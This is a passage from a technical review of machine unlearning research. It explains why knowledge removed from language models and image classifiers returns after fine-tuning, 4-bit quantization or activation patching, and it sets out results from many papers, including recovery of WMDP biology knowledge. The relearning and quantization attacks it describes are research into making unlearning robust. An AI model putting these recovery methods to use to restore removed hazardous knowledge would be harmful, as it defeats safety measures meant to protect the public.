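The error is the mean squared difference from the original model's logits, the values a model gives each possible next token before converting them into probabilities. Hong and colleagues averaged it over the next 30 tokens for ten questions about each concept. A score of 0 means that the restoration removed none of the error, and a score of 0.8 means that it removed four-fifths.

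| What they restored | Recovery score |
|---|---|
| Value vectors, in any layers | below 0.001 |
| Attention outputs, in middle or late layers | above 0.3 |
| MLP coefficients, in the last two or three layers | 0.8 or more |
| Coefficients and attention outputs together | above 0.9 at the peak |

Restoring attention in one layer also changes the input to later MLPs, and therefore their coefficients. To separate the effects, Hong and colleagues repeated the experiment while holding the other two components at their unlearned values in all later layers. Restoring attention alone then scored only about 0.08 on LLaMA and 0.2 on OLMo, whereas restoring the coefficients of the last three layers still scored 0.8 or more. They conclude that unlearning works mainly through these late coefficients, and suggest that fine-tuning changes coefficients because this alters behaviour more quickly than rewriting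 the stored content.

They also found that over successive epochs of unlearning with DPO, GradDiff and two versions of NPO, the model's answers to unrelated questions drifted from the original ones along with its answers about the target concept. This would be expected if unlearning disturbs mechanisms that the model uses to retrieve all its knowledge, though any imprecise change to the weights could have the same effect.

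### What a patch carries with it

These results do not show that the unlearned model still stores the facts. The patched coefficients come from the original model, which has already processed the question and computed the answer by its last layers. Its activations there may contain the answer, so patching them into the unlearned model may supply the answer directly.

An experiment in *TULIP* (Kim, Shen and colleagues, 2026) shows how easily copying activations between models can bring in knowledge that the receiving model lacks. The researchers fine-tuned one copy of Llama-3.1-8B on all of TOFU's invented authors, and another on all but the 5 per cent that a model is supposed to forget. The second copy, which is the benchmark's retrained reference model, predicted 61 per cent of the tokens in the forget answers, presumably because many of them are ordinary words. When the researchers replaced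 one of its activation vectors, at the last position of the text, with the corresponding vector from the first copy, accuracy rose to 100 per cent. The second copy had never seen these authors, so the missing information must have come with the vector.

A model that stores none of the facts could therefore still score high after patching. This objection applies less directly to the coefficient experiment, because Kim and colleagues replaced the whole vector, while coefficients only scale value vectors that the unlearned model already has. But those value vectors need not hold the facts. A model that had never read about Harry Potter could still write the word "wizard", so it presumably has value vectors in its late layers that would produce the word with the right coefficients. The control would be to patch the same coefficients into a model that never learned the concept. Hong and colleagues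 did not run this control, and no such model was available for a concept from pretraining. The control would be easy to run with TOFU.

The near-zero score for value vectors is also weaker evidence than it looks. If unlearning has driven a coefficient to zero, restoring the value vector adds nothing to the output, whether or not unlearning had changed that vector. The coefficient experiment is better evidence that the value vectors survived. With the original coefficients restored, the unlearned model's own value vectors in the last layers produced nearly the original output, so they cannot have changed much. This result provides little evidence about value vectors in the middle layers, where the model is thought to recall its facts.

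The patching experiment shows that unlearning affects the output mostly through the last MLPs. It does not show which weights unlearning changed, since an edit in layer 6 would also alter the coefficients in layer 30. The researchers also did no fine-tuning after unlearning, so the link from late coefficients to fast relearning is an inference.

### Whether the changes concentrate in late layers

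Other measurements suggest that much of the change occurs in the later layers. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) compares a model's activations on the same inputs before and after unlearning, and reports that they stayed nearly the same through the first two-thirds of the layers and diverged sharply only after that.

Image classifiers show a similar pattern. *An Illusion of Unlearning?* (2026) used linear probes, simple classifiers trained on a model's activations to test what information they contain, and found that the probes could still recognise the classes the model had supposedly forgotten. Unlearning had mainly turned the final layer's weights away from those classes and left the features in earlier layers in place.

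*Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning* (2026) offers a reason why unlearning changes the late layers most. In ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, the last two of the four main blocks and the output layer accounted for about 92 per cent of the squared gradient of the forget loss on one dataset. Gradient descent moves weights in proportion to their gradients, so it changes these late parts most. Methods that updated only selected weights changed the same regions. The explanation applies less well to language models, because researchers usually train them with AdamW or similar optimizers, which even out differences in gradient size.

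Similar early layers do not prove that a model has kept the knowledge. *Benchmarking Unlearning for Vision Transformers* (2026) compared original, unlearned and retrained models, and the early layers were highly similar in every pairing. A retrained model never sees the forget set, but it also learns to detect edges and textures, so its early layers resemble the original's. Probes have the same weakness, because features learned from other classes may be enough for a probe to recognise a class that the model never saw.

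A better test would remove the upstream traces and see whether relearning slows down. *Lost but not erased* (2026) did something close to this with speech models that were trained on one language and then switched to another, as happens to a child adopted abroad. Models that had once known German needed fewer steps to relearn it to 70 per cent accuracy than models whose first language had been English. The researchers then swapped groups of layers between models. The difference in relearning speed was consistently smallest when they swapped the earliest layers, so much of the advantage must have come from those layers. The study examined ordinary forgetting in speech models, not deliberate unlearning in language models, but it had a control group and tied the surviving traces to relearning speed, a link that similarity scores cannot establish.

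RMU is hard to reconcile with the claim that unlearning changes only late steps. In a 32-layer model, it edits layers 5 to 7, yet the knowledge comes back at least as easily as after other methods. *Layer-Targeted Multilingual Knowledge Erasure in Large Language Models* (2026) applied RMU at layer 30 of Llama-3.1-8B, and it had little effect, with accuracy on the English forget set staying at 86.0 per cent, about where it had started. The paper's explanation is that earlier layers had already retrieved the knowledge. For RMU, the view therefore needs a weaker form, in which the edit disrupts a few layers and the knowledge survives in the others, most of which come after the edit.

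### Neurons that hold the answer down

Unlearning could also leave a fact in place and add something that works against it. Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Erase or Hide?*, argue that this is common. They call the inhibiting units spurious unlearning neurons, where a neuron is any single number in the output of an attention or MLP module. They estimate a neuron's influence on the correct answer y to a question x with an attribution score:

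    A = h · ∂P(y|x)/∂h

Here h is the neuron's activation on one token of the text, and P(y|x) is the probability that the model gives to the answer. The derivative measures how much that probability would change if h rose slightly. A neuron with a positive score supports the answer and one with a negative score inhibits it. Each neuron has a score for every token, so Yang and colleagues take its highest score as its supporting influence and its lowest as its inhibiting influence. For each neuron, they then average two differences over the forget set:

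    lost support      D⁺ = (highest A before unlearning) − (highest A after)
    added inhibition  D⁻ = (lowest A before unlearning) − (lowest A after)

If unlearning erased the knowledge, lost support should be large. The researchers set negative differences to zero, so a fall below zero did not count as further lost support.

They tested this on FaithUn, a set of 664 questions about 200 celebrities the models knew from pretraining. Most of the unlearning methods added substantially more inhibition than they removed support. With GradDiff on Llama-3.2-3B, support fell only in the last layers. Inhibition grew mainly in the parts of attention that determine which earlier tokens are read. The researchers interpret this as cutting the connections between tokens. The growth of inhibition in attention fits poorly with the patching results, in which attention had little effect of its own, though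 the models, data and measures were all different.

The attribution formula may exaggerate the growth in inhibition. If the answer is a single token, the derivative of its probability with respect to its logit is P(1 − P), which is 0.0099 when P is 0.99 and 0.25 when P is 0.5. A model that has become less sure of an answer will therefore tend to have larger scores of both signs, even if its neurons' roles haven't changed. Yang and colleagues found that positive scores also grew after GradDiff and describe this as competition between positive and negative influences, but some of the growth may come from the formula.

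Their relearning experiments are a more direct test. They fine-tuned the unlearned models on 10 or 30 per cent of the forget questions and tested them on the rest, or fine-tuned them on 1,000 general instructions from a dataset called Alpaca. They tested only on questions that the unlearned model had answered wrongly, so accuracy started at zero. The table gives accuracy after relearning, in per cent:

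| Method | Llama-3.2, 10% of forget set | Llama-3.2, 30% | Llama-3.2, Alpaca | Qwen-2.5, 10% of forget set | Qwen-2.5, 30% | Qwen-2.5, Alpaca |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GA | 68.4 | 73.3 | 16.7 | 52.6 | 66.7 | 63.6 |
| GradDiff | 48.1 | 54.8 | 33.3 | 27.8 | 42.9 | 23.3 |
| NPO | 18.3 | 18.8 | 18.6 | 23.3 | 47.9 | 18.2 |
| RMU | 52.6 | 75.5 | 14.3 | 42.1 | 46.7 | 23.8 |
| SSIUU | 14.8 | 14.3 | 13.3 | 4.8 | 29.4 | 13.0 |

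SSIUU (Suppressing Spurious Unlearning Neurons for Robust Unlearning) is the researchers' own method. It adds a penalty to GradDiff:

    L_SSIUU = L_GradDiff + λ · sum of (A_previous − A_current)²

The sum covers the units that currently inhibit the answer and compares each unit's attribution with its value one training step earlier. To save computation, the method scores individual weights instead of activations. The penalty discourages unlearning from strengthening inhibition, so unlearning has to reduce the loss by weakening support for the answer instead. Models unlearned with SSIUU recovered the least in all six columns. SSIUU also preserved more neighbouring knowledge than GradDiff. In Llama, accuracy on questions outside the forget set was 84.7 per cent with SSIUU, 81.0 with GradDiff and 89.2 in the original model.

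Preventing inhibition made relearning slower, as expected if inhibition is what makes relearning fast. This is better evidence than a correlation, but the numbers are rough. The forget set is 5 per cent of 664 questions, or about 33, and perhaps 20 remained after the researchers removed the correctly answered ones and the training examples, so each question changes the score by about five percentage points. Each question also has three options, so a model that guessed would get about a third right, and only scores well above 33 per cent suggest that the model had kept the answers. NPO in Llama stays below that level throughout, and among the Alpaca results only GA in Qwen is clearly above it.

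On TOFU, where the score measures overlap with the original answer, Llama's score after unlearning with SSIUU rose from 17.8 to 31.8 when the model was retrained on 10 per cent of the forget set. The score rose from 19.3 to 45.4 with GradDiff and from 14.0 to 88.0 with RMU. After fine-tuning on Alpaca, SSIUU and GradDiff both scored about 21. SSIUU's penalty therefore slows relearning from forget data but does not prevent it. The researchers didn't retrain a model that had never seen TOFU's fictional authors on the same data, so the rise to 31.8 may include some new learning.

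SSIUU also depends on the strength of its penalty, λ. On FaithUn, the model was highly vulnerable to relearning at λ = 0.0001, and from 0.01 upwards it began to lose knowledge it should have kept. Of the values tested, only 0.001 avoided both problems.

### Scores that collapse while features survive

Xu and colleagues looked for the same pattern by comparing the activations of the original, unlearned and relearned models at every layer, using four measurements.

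Two of these rely on principal components, the directions in activation space along which activations vary most. PCA similarity is the cosine of the angle between the first principal component before and after unlearning, so a value near 1 means that direction has barely changed. PCA shift measures how far the average activation has moved in the plane of the original model's first two components. Mean PCA distance is the average length of that movement over all layers.

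Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares how two models group the same inputs. For each model, the researcher builds a table of similarities between the activations for every pair of inputs. After centring the two tables, K and L, the score is

    CKA = ⟨K, L⟩ / (‖K‖ · ‖L‖)

where ⟨K, L⟩ multiplies the tables entry by entry and adds up the products. A score of 1 means that the two models see the same similarities between inputs, and a score near 0 means that their similarities are unrelated. The last measurement, Fisher information, is the average squared gradient for each weight, which estimates how sensitive the model's output is to that weight.

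The main experiments tested unlearning of scientific abstracts and computer code in Yi-6B. After a single unlearning request, all four measurements barely changed. Forget accuracy fell, then returned to roughly its original level once the model was retrained on the forget set.

The results were more dramatic when the researchers sent 100 unlearning requests one after another. The original model had scored 78.9 per cent on the forget set and 65.5 on the retain set. The table gives the results for gradient ascent at three learning rates, which set the size of each training step:

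| Learning rate | Forget accuracy, unlearned | Forget accuracy, relearned | Retain accuracy, unlearned | Retain accuracy, relearned | Mean PCA distance on forget data, unlearned | Mean PCA distance, relearned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000003 | 16.8 | 80.8 | 14.4 | 65.2 | 9.6 | 2.1 |
| 0.000005 | 9.1 | 80.0 | 6.2 | 65.0 | 11.5 | 1.4 |
| 0.00003 | 0.0 | 2.1 | 0.0 | 1.8 | 133.2 | 104.6 |

A model at 9 per cent accuracy and one at 0 per cent both look ruined, but the first recovered completely and the second never did. The first model's activations had moved little, while the second's had moved more than ten times as far. Because accuracy doesn't distinguish these cases, Xu and colleagues sort forgetting into four regimes by whether it is reversible and whether it is catastrophic. The first two rows are reversible and catastrophic, and the last is irreversible and catastrophic. A single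 unlearning request usually leads to reversible, non-catastrophic forgetting. The ideal is irreversible, non-catastrophic forgetting, in which the model permanently loses the forget set and keeps everything else.

The researchers came close to the ideal only with WAGLE, a method that updates just the most influential weights. After 50 unlearning requests, forget accuracy was 27.8 per cent, and relearning on unrelated text raised it only to 31.5, but retain accuracy had dropped from 65.5 to 51.4. The researchers call this forgetting "seemingly irreversible". Their caution is justified because they did not let these models relearn from the forget set, a tenth of which had been enough to restore performance in their main experiments. They also set no numerical thresholds between the regimes. One of their examples of reversible forgetting, an NPO run, had 71.6 per cent accuracy after unlearning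 and 71.2 after relearning.

Their explanation of the table treats unlearning as a small change to each layer of the network:

    f_new(x) − f(x) ≈ sum of the effects of changing one layer at a time
                      + sum of the joint effects of changing two layers
                      + ...

When the changes are small or confined to a few layers, the first sum dominates. Features in most of the network survive, and a short round of training can undo the remaining changes. When large changes occur in many layers, the joint effects build up and the features themselves are lost.

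Small changes near the output can still ruin the scores. Suppose the right token has a logit of 12.0 and the runner-up has 11.5. If the first falls by 0.3 and the second rises by 0.3, the model outputs the wrong token, although everything it computed before the last layer is the same. If this happens for most tokens, accuracy falls towards zero while CKA in the earlier layers remains close to 1.

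The recovery of retain accuracy is the most convincing part of this evidence. In the second row of the table, it rose from 6.2 to 65.0 per cent after training on the forget set alone. That brief training cannot have taught the model everything else, so its general abilities must have survived. The forget accuracy is less informative because the model relearned from the same data it was tested on. CKA and the PCA measurements describe the bulk of the activations, and a particular abstract accounts for very little of the variation across inputs, so a model could forget it without any visible change in these scores. A retrained model would probably score close to 1 as well.

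### Whether edits to the lookup layers last longer

If unlearning fails because it leaves the lookup of facts unchanged, editing the lookup should make relearning harder. Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, tested this on Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B. Their main dataset lists 1,567 athletes who play basketball, baseball or football. They trained probes to predict an athlete's sport from the activations after each layer, and inferred that the model looks up the sport in the layers where the probes' accuracy rose sharply. They then edited only the MLPs in these layers, training the model to name a wrong sport for 16 or 64 athletes.

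For comparison, they made the same edits to components chosen by output tracing, and let each approach change the same number of weights. Output tracing ranks parts of the model by how much they affect the final answer. In causal tracing, the standard example, the researcher corrupts the question and then restores one component at a time to see how much this recovers the right answer.

After the edits, they fine-tuned the models on the true sports of half the athletes and tested them on the other half. Models edited with causal tracing recovered up to 63 per cent of the forgotten information, while those with edited lookup layers recovered about 20 per cent. If these figures are plain accuracies, 20 per cent is below the third expected from random guessing, which would mean that the models were still giving the wrong sports they had learned.

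After edits chosen by output tracing, a probe could still read the original sport almost perfectly from early-layer activations. Probes recovered less of this information after edits to the lookup layers than after any other kind of edit. Unlike patching, probing uses only the edited model's activations, so it brings in nothing from the original model.

However, the relearning result comes from only one task. In a second task, the model had to forget every athlete in a sport, and relearning was too easy whichever layers the researchers edited, because knowing the answer for half of the basketball players reveals it for the other half. With CounterFact, a dataset of miscellaneous facts, relearning recovered nothing in any version. Guo and colleagues also replaced the old answer with a new one in these tests, which may be harder to reverse than discouraging the old answer.

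A separate group, Guo, Wen and colleagues (2025), argues in *Beyond Superficial Forgetting* that a few "cover layers" learn to filter out the answer and then keep the unlearning gradient from reaching the layers that store it. Their method, KUnBR, first applies GradDiff to the whole model. It then takes the blocks of layers with the largest gradients on the forget set, inserts them into the original model, freezes everything else, and unlearns again. The frozen layers cannot learn to hide the answer, so the change has to happen in the inserted layers. The last two layers had by far the largest gradients, but the researchers excluded them because they suspected the gradients reflected the layers' role in producing output rather than stored knowledge.

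KUnBR did well on Deeb and Roger's retraining test. On historical dates in a Llama model, retraining raised accuracy from 25.9 to 68.3 per cent after GradDiff, but only from 25.9 to 36.0 after KUnBR. On the WMDP questions, it raised accuracy from 30.5 to 62.4 per cent after GradDiff and from 29.2 to 38.8 after KUnBR. On random birthdays in Zephyr, though, the two methods finished nearly level, with KUnBR at 47.1 per cent and GradDiff at 46.5. KUnBR's advantage fits the idea that late layers shield the stored facts, but KUnBR also unlearns for longer than GradDiff, which may account for part of it.

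Work from 2026 does not support a simple rule of editing early layers. *ZeroUnlearn* (2026) used causal tracing on Llama models and found that the MLPs with the strongest effect on the subject of a question were often in the bottom layers. Editing those layers significantly damaged the models' general abilities, so the method edits middle layers. In *Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026), editing only four early layers of Llama-3.2-1B gave worse forgetting than editing four middle and late layers. The early edits also lowered the utility score from about 2.9 to 2.05, while the middle and late edits left it unchanged. *KUDA* (2026) reports that unlearning works better in layers where MLPs have a strong causal effect on the answer than in layers where attention does, and that choosing deeper layers does not always help.

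These findings contradict the athlete experiment less than they seem to. It is not surprising that edits to a model's first layers do wide damage, since those layers process every kind of text, but the model may look up facts in later layers. The layer comparisons also measure how well a model forgets and what else it loses, which may not predict how fast it relearns.

The right layer may also differ between facts. For each token of TOFU's forget answers, Kim and colleagues found the earliest layer at which grafting in an activation made the retrained model give the right token, with the same result at every later layer. This layer varied widely between inputs, so TULIP estimates it for each input and applies the unlearning loss there, which changes only the layers up to that point. On the 5 per cent split with Llama-3.1-8B, TULIP's forget quality was 0.89, against 0.24 for NPO and 0.14 for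 RMU. It held up when the researchers rephrased the questions but fell to 0.30 when they rounded the weights to 4 bits. The researchers did not test relearning.

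## The view that the weights stay too close to the original

TULIP's forget quality may have dropped after rounding only because rounding damaged the model. But rounding may also have erased the small changes that unlearning had made, leaving a model close to the original.

Some researchers argue that fine-tuning reverses unlearning because the unlearned weights are still close to the original weights, with no loss barrier between them. The original model has low loss on both the forget set and the retain set because it was trained on both. Unlearning moves the weights away from this point and usually also harms performance on other data a little. Training on ordinary data repairs that damage by moving the weights towards the nearest point with low loss, which is close to the original, so the forgotten knowledge returns too.

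A simplified case shows why it matters that the step is both short and unobstructed. Suppose the loss on the retain set rises like a smooth bowl around the original weights, so that a model at distance s from them has an extra loss of (h/2)·s², where h measures how steep the bowl is. One step of gradient descent with learning rate η changes the distance to

    s_new = (1 − η·h) · s

If the learning rate η times the curvature h is 0.01, the distance halves about every 69 steps, so a model that starts twice as far away needs only about 69 more steps to return. Extra distance slows the return more with Adam and similar optimizers, because their steps are roughly the same size however steep the loss is. If the edit moves the model far enough to reach a different basin of the retain loss, training on the retain set will lead somewhere other than the original weights. If the retain loss is flat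 in the direction of the edit, h is zero and training on the retain set doesn't pull the model back.

This view is compatible with the idea that unlearning changes only retrieval, since weights that have barely moved will still store most of what they stored before. But it suggests a different remedy, which is to move the weights further from the original. If closeness is the problem, this should make unlearning last longer, whichever layers change.

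### Image classifiers that recover from the retain set alone

The main evidence comes from *From Dormant to Deleted* (Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues, 2025), which studies image classifiers. These are small enough to retrain, so the researchers could compare every unlearned model with one that had never seen the forget set. They could also measure forgetting by accuracy, which doesn't depend on how a question is phrased.

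Their main model was ResNet-18, which has about 11 million weights. They trained it on CIFAR-10, a collection of 50,000 small training pictures in ten classes, and then made it forget 500 of the 5,000 aeroplane pictures. Training took 300 epochs (passes through the data) and unlearning took 100. They then fine-tuned each model for 10 epochs at a low learning rate, using the retain set alone or the retain set with 10 or 100 of the forgotten pictures. They measured accuracy on the forgotten pictures left out of this fine-tuning.

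The experiment is informative only if the forget set holds unusual pictures. A typical aeroplane looks like thousands of others, so a model that never saw it will still recognise it, and recognising it is no evidence that a model has kept anything about it. When the forget set held typical pictures, the retrained model classified them almost perfectly before any relearning. It did nearly as well on a random selection, because most pictures are typical. Siddiqui and colleagues therefore chose the pictures with the lowest consistency scores, a published measure of how well each example fits the regularities in the rest of the data. The retrained model got fewer than half of these right. Deeb and Roger's test follows the same reasoning, using facts that can't be inferred from other facts.

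Three methods looked successful at first because each lowered forget accuracy to near the retrained model's level of about 50 per cent. SCRUB trains the model to disagree with the original on the forget set and agree with it on the retain set. Circuit Breakers, a relative of RMU, pushes the activations on forgotten pictures away from the original ones. Random Relabeling trains the model on random labels for the forgotten pictures. After fine-tuning on the retain set alone, forget accuracy rose to nearly 100 per cent for all three, while the retrained model stayed at about 50 after the same fine-tuning. The result was similar when the 500 atypical pictures came from all ten classes, though the retrained model scored much lower in that case.

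The fine-tuning data contained none of the forgotten pictures, and the retrained model gained no accuracy from it, so the recovered accuracy must come from traces of the original training. Few relearning experiments on language models have such a clean control.

Siddiqui and colleagues found that a SCRUB model recovered more forget accuracy when fine-tuned on the retain set, which it had already trained on, than on unseen test pictures. The difference was largest when the fine-tuning data included few or no forgotten pictures. This fits the idea that fine-tuning moves the weights back towards the original, since the original weights had a low loss on the retain set.

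Tests of the unlearned models' outputs did not show that fine-tuning would reverse the unlearning. A simple membership-inference attack, which uses a model's loss on a picture to guess whether the picture was in the training data, was right 51.6 per cent of the time for SCRUB, 55.0 per cent for Circuit Breakers and 52.2 per cent for the retrained model. Random guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. Siddiqui and colleagues also tried Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), a method designed to help language models withstand fine-tuning, but it added no resistance in these classifiers.

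### Weight distance and linear mode connectivity

Siddiqui and colleagues then asked what distinguished the few methods that held up better. They measured weight distance, the L2 norm of the difference between the original weights θ_o and the unlearned weights θ_u:

    d = ‖θ_u − θ_o‖ = square root of the sum, over all weights, of (change in the weight)²

We can sensibly compare this distance only between models of the same size. If every weight changes by 0.001, the distance is about 3.3 for a model with 11 million weights and about 84 for one with 7 billion.

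Random Relabeling, SCRUB and Circuit Breakers moved the weights only a little, and models unlearned with them recovered almost completely. Two older methods moved the weights further and resisted relearning better. Catastrophic Forgetting trains only on the retain set and uses weight decay, which shrinks weights that the retain set does not need. L1 Sparse also trains only on the retain set but uses an L1 penalty instead of weight decay. Training on the retain set without either penalty did not make the model forget at all. Across the twelve methods, those that moved the weights further from the original generally resisted relearning better.

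Distance does not show what lies between two models. For this, the researchers used linear mode connectivity, which looks at models on the straight line between two sets of weights:

    θ(t) = (1 − t) · θ_o + t · θ_u,   with t running from 0 to 1

Two models are linearly connected if performance does not collapse at the points on the straight line between their weights, and separated by a barrier if it does. The researchers computed these intermediate models and measured their accuracy on the test, retain and forget sets. A ResNet also stores running averages of its activations, which it uses to rescale them, so they interpolated those averages as well.

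They found no barrier between the original and the SCRUB model. They did find barriers for Catastrophic Forgetting and L1 Sparse, which resisted relearning better, and for retraining, even though the retrained model started from the same random weights as the original.

A model can have a large loss barrier between its weights and the original ones without moving far from them. Connectivity-Based Fine-Tuning (CBFT) trains the model to have a high loss at the midpoint between its current weights and the original ones, while keeping a low loss on the retain set at its current weights. It produced a larger barrier than the other methods but left the model relatively close to the original. On CIFAR-10, it resisted relearning less well than methods that moved the weights a long way. Siddiqui and colleagues conclude that distance predicts resistance more reliably, and suggest that CBFT is less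 effective because it acts on the model's outputs and so affects the weights only indirectly. However, CBFT resisted relearning significantly on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, so which measure predicts better may depend on the task.

Neither a large distance from the original weights nor a barrier is enough by itself to prevent fast relearning. Swapping two neurons in a layer, together with their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves a network's output unchanged. Reordering all the neurons of an unlearned model in this way could put it far from the original, probably with a barrier between them, yet it would relearn as fast as before. Distance can therefore predict relearning only among models produced in ordinary ways, where a large distance usually means that training has made a substantive change.

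### Moving the weights on purpose

If distance itself slows relearning, methods that aim for it should do well. Siddiqui and colleagues tested two. Weight Distortion adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to every weight and then trains the model on the retain set. In a model with 11 million weights, the noise alone produces a distance of about 66. Weight Dist Reg adds no noise but rewards distance directly by minimising

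    L = L_retain − β · ‖θ − θ_o‖

where β sets how much distance counts. These two methods produced the largest distances of all and were significantly more resistant to relearning on CIFAR-10 than earlier methods.

Neither method uses the forget set. Both push the weights away from the original while training on the retain set to preserve what the model should keep. The forgotten pictures disappear because nothing in this training maintains them, so the methods resemble partial retraining. This also makes it hard to attribute the results to distance, since the noise in Weight Distortion destroys stored detail as well as moving the weights.

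The cost shows up in accuracy on the test set. The table gives results on CIFAR-10 before and after fine-tuning on the retain set alone, in per cent:

| Method | Epochs of unlearning | Test accuracy, unlearned | Forget accuracy, unlearned | Test accuracy, after fine-tuning | Forget accuracy, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic Forgetting | 1 | 93.8 | 100.0 | 93.7 | 100.0 |
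| Catastrophic Forgetting | 10 | 92.5 | 94.5 | 93.4 | 99.3 |
| Catastrophic Forgetting | 100 | 88.2 | 41.8 | 92.8 | 66.1 |
| Weight Distortion | 1 | 84.5 | 43.5 | 90.1 | 61.1 |
| Weight Distortion | 100 | 86.0 | 45.8 | 89.6 | 58.6 |

One epoch of Catastrophic Forgetting barely changes the model, so its test accuracy of 93.8 per cent approximates the original model's. Weight Distortion immediately lost about nine points and was still about four points down after fine-tuning, but it gained most of its resistance in a single epoch, whereas Catastrophic Forgetting needed all 100. Those 100 epochs of unlearning took about two and a half hours, and training the original model took about three, so a developer might as well retrain.

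Resistance to relearning was also incomplete. Forget accuracy rose from about 44 to 61 per cent in the model unlearned with Weight Distortion, while it stayed at about 50 per cent in the retrained model. The methods that resisted relearning best generally had the lowest test accuracy, which Siddiqui and colleagues describe as a fundamental tension.

*Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) later applied the same idea by repeatedly mixing the trained weights with freshly drawn random ones, which amounts to weight decay plus noise. Enough repetitions would bring the weights close to those of an untrained model.

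### Rounding brings text back in language models

The best evidence that unlearned language models stay close to their originals comes from rounding, usually called quantization. Companies round weights to fewer bits so that models need less memory. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, a different group from the one that proposed NPO, rounded unlearned models from MUSE, the benchmark of news articles and Harry Potter books. They measured how closely the models continued passages from the forget set, on a scale where 100 is a perfect match. These are the scores for the books:

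| Model | Full precision | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 |
| Retrained | 14.3 | not given | 13.6 |
| GradDiff | 0.0 | 0.8 | 17.9 |
| GA with a penalty for changed predictions on retain data | 13.0 | 12.4 | 75.6 |
| NPO with the same penalty | 12.4 | 11.7 | 70.9 |
| NPO with a retain loss | 0.4 | 0.9 | 66.0 |

Rounding the weights to 8 bits had almost no effect. At 4 bits, three of the four unlearned models recited the books nearly as well as the original did at the same precision. The retrained model did not improve, so rounding does not make models recite Harry Potter in general. Across all the methods with some protection for the retain set, the average share of forgotten knowledge that the models kept rose from 21 per cent before rounding to 83 per cent at 4 bits. The second figure appears to use the rounded original as its baseline, since the paper's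 figure of 89 per cent for GA with the penalty matches 75.6 divided by 85.3.

GA without any protection for the retain set stayed at zero after rounding, but that model had also lost all the knowledge it was supposed to keep. Two techniques that use general text to adjust the rounding gave much the same results on the news articles as simple rounding.

Simple rounding replaces a weight w with the nearest multiple of a step size Δ:

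    rounded w = Δ · round(w / Δ),   where Δ = (largest absolute weight in the group) / 2^(N−1)

When weights are rounded to 4 bits, the step between rounded values is 16 times larger than with 8 bits. Suppose the largest weight in a group is 0.5 and unlearning changes each weight by 0.001. With 4 bits the step is 0.0625, so if the weights are spread evenly, only about 1.6 per cent of them will cross into a different rounding interval. The rest will round to the same value as in the original model. With 8 bits the step is 0.0039, and about a quarter of the weights will cross. Zhang and colleagues state that a change must exceed the step to survive rounding. This is too strict, because a weight near a boundary can cross with a tiny change, but the comparison between 4 and 8 bits does not depend on that claim.

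Proponents of this view attribute the small weight changes to how people run unlearning. MUSE uses a peak learning rate of 0.00001, and TOFU goes as low as 0.0000005, whereas Meta trained Llama-3-8B at a peak of 0.0003. A retain loss further limits how far the weights move. People make both choices to preserve the model's general ability.

In a relearning test, fine-tuning may have taught the model what it appears to remember. Simple rounding of the weights avoids this problem because it adds no data, so anything the model recites afterwards was already in its weights. But the rounding experiment involves no fine-tuning, so it tests how close the weights stayed to the original weights more directly than it tests relearning.

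Siddiqui and colleagues found no such effect in their image classifiers. As they reduced the number of bits, forget accuracy stayed where unlearning had left it until the models collapsed at around 8 bits. Some collapsed models scored perfectly on the forget set, but only because they labelled every picture as an aeroplane. SCRUB models, which lay close to the original and recovered fully after fine-tuning, did not recover after rounding. The researchers suggest that language models are vulnerable because they have far more weights, each of which needs to change very little. However, language models recovered at 4 bits and not at 8, and the classifiers stopped working before they reached 4, so the two were never compared at the precision where recovery occurred.

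Zhang and colleagues also tried a remedy, SURE, which raises the learning rate but updates only the parts of the model with the largest gradients on the forget set. It lowered the score for the rounded NPO model with a retain loss from 66.0 to 0.0, and for the rounded GA model with the penalty from 75.6 to 16.4. SURE reduced general ability in some cases. With GradDiff, for example, it cut the score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, from 35.1 to 0.2. Its results were also highly sensitive to the settings. The experiments show that larger updates survive rounding better, but Zhang and colleagues did not test whether those updates slow relearning.

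### Flat surroundings slow relearning

Weight distance measures how far the unlearned model is from the original. A related question is how far a model can move from its unlearned state before it stops forgetting. Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, approached this with sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), a training technique that looks for weights whose neighbours also have a low loss. Applied to unlearning, it solves

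    minimise over θ:   [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ of L_forget(θ + δ) ] + λ · L_retain(θ)

Here δ is a change to the weights and ρ limits its size. The unlearning loss L_forget is low when the model has forgotten. The inner step therefore finds the small change that would undo the forgetting most, and the outer step trains the model to forget even after that change. Finding the worst change exactly would be too slow, so SAM approximates it with a step of length ρ up the gradient:

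    δ ≈ ρ · g / ‖g‖,   where g is the gradient of L_forget

For small ρ, this is roughly the same as adding ρ·‖g‖ to the loss. The added term penalises steepness, so training favours places where the forgetting loss is flat.

Fan and colleagues added SAM to NPO and unlearned the WMDP biology material from Zephyr-7B. They then fine-tuned the models on a few examples from the forget set, averaging over five random draws. They also tried four other ways of smoothing the loss. The table shows accuracy on the biology questions in per cent, where a lower number means more forgetting. The original model scored about 64 in Li and colleagues' experiments.

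| Method | MMLU, unlearned | Biology, unlearned | After 20 examples, 1 epoch | After 60 examples, 1 epoch | After 20 examples, 3 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 44 | 26 | 43 | 63 | 63 |
| NPO + SAM | 42 | 26 | 30 | 55 | 41 |
| NPO + random changes to the weights | 41 | 26 | 35 | 59 | 58 |
| NPO + penalty on curvature | 43 | 25 | 38 | 57 | 48 |
| NPO + penalty on the gradient's size | 45 | 27 | 39 | 57 | 57 |
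| NPO + averaging weights during training | 46 | 26 | 31 | 60 | 57 |

All five additions slowed recovery, SAM the most, but fine-tuning the SAM model on 60 examples still raised its accuracy from 26% to 55%. SAM also helped when the fine-tuning data were news articles, maths problems or film reviews, and when Fan and colleagues added it to GradDiff and RMU. MMLU accuracy was low for all the NPO models, including plain NPO, so smoothing did not cause most of that loss.

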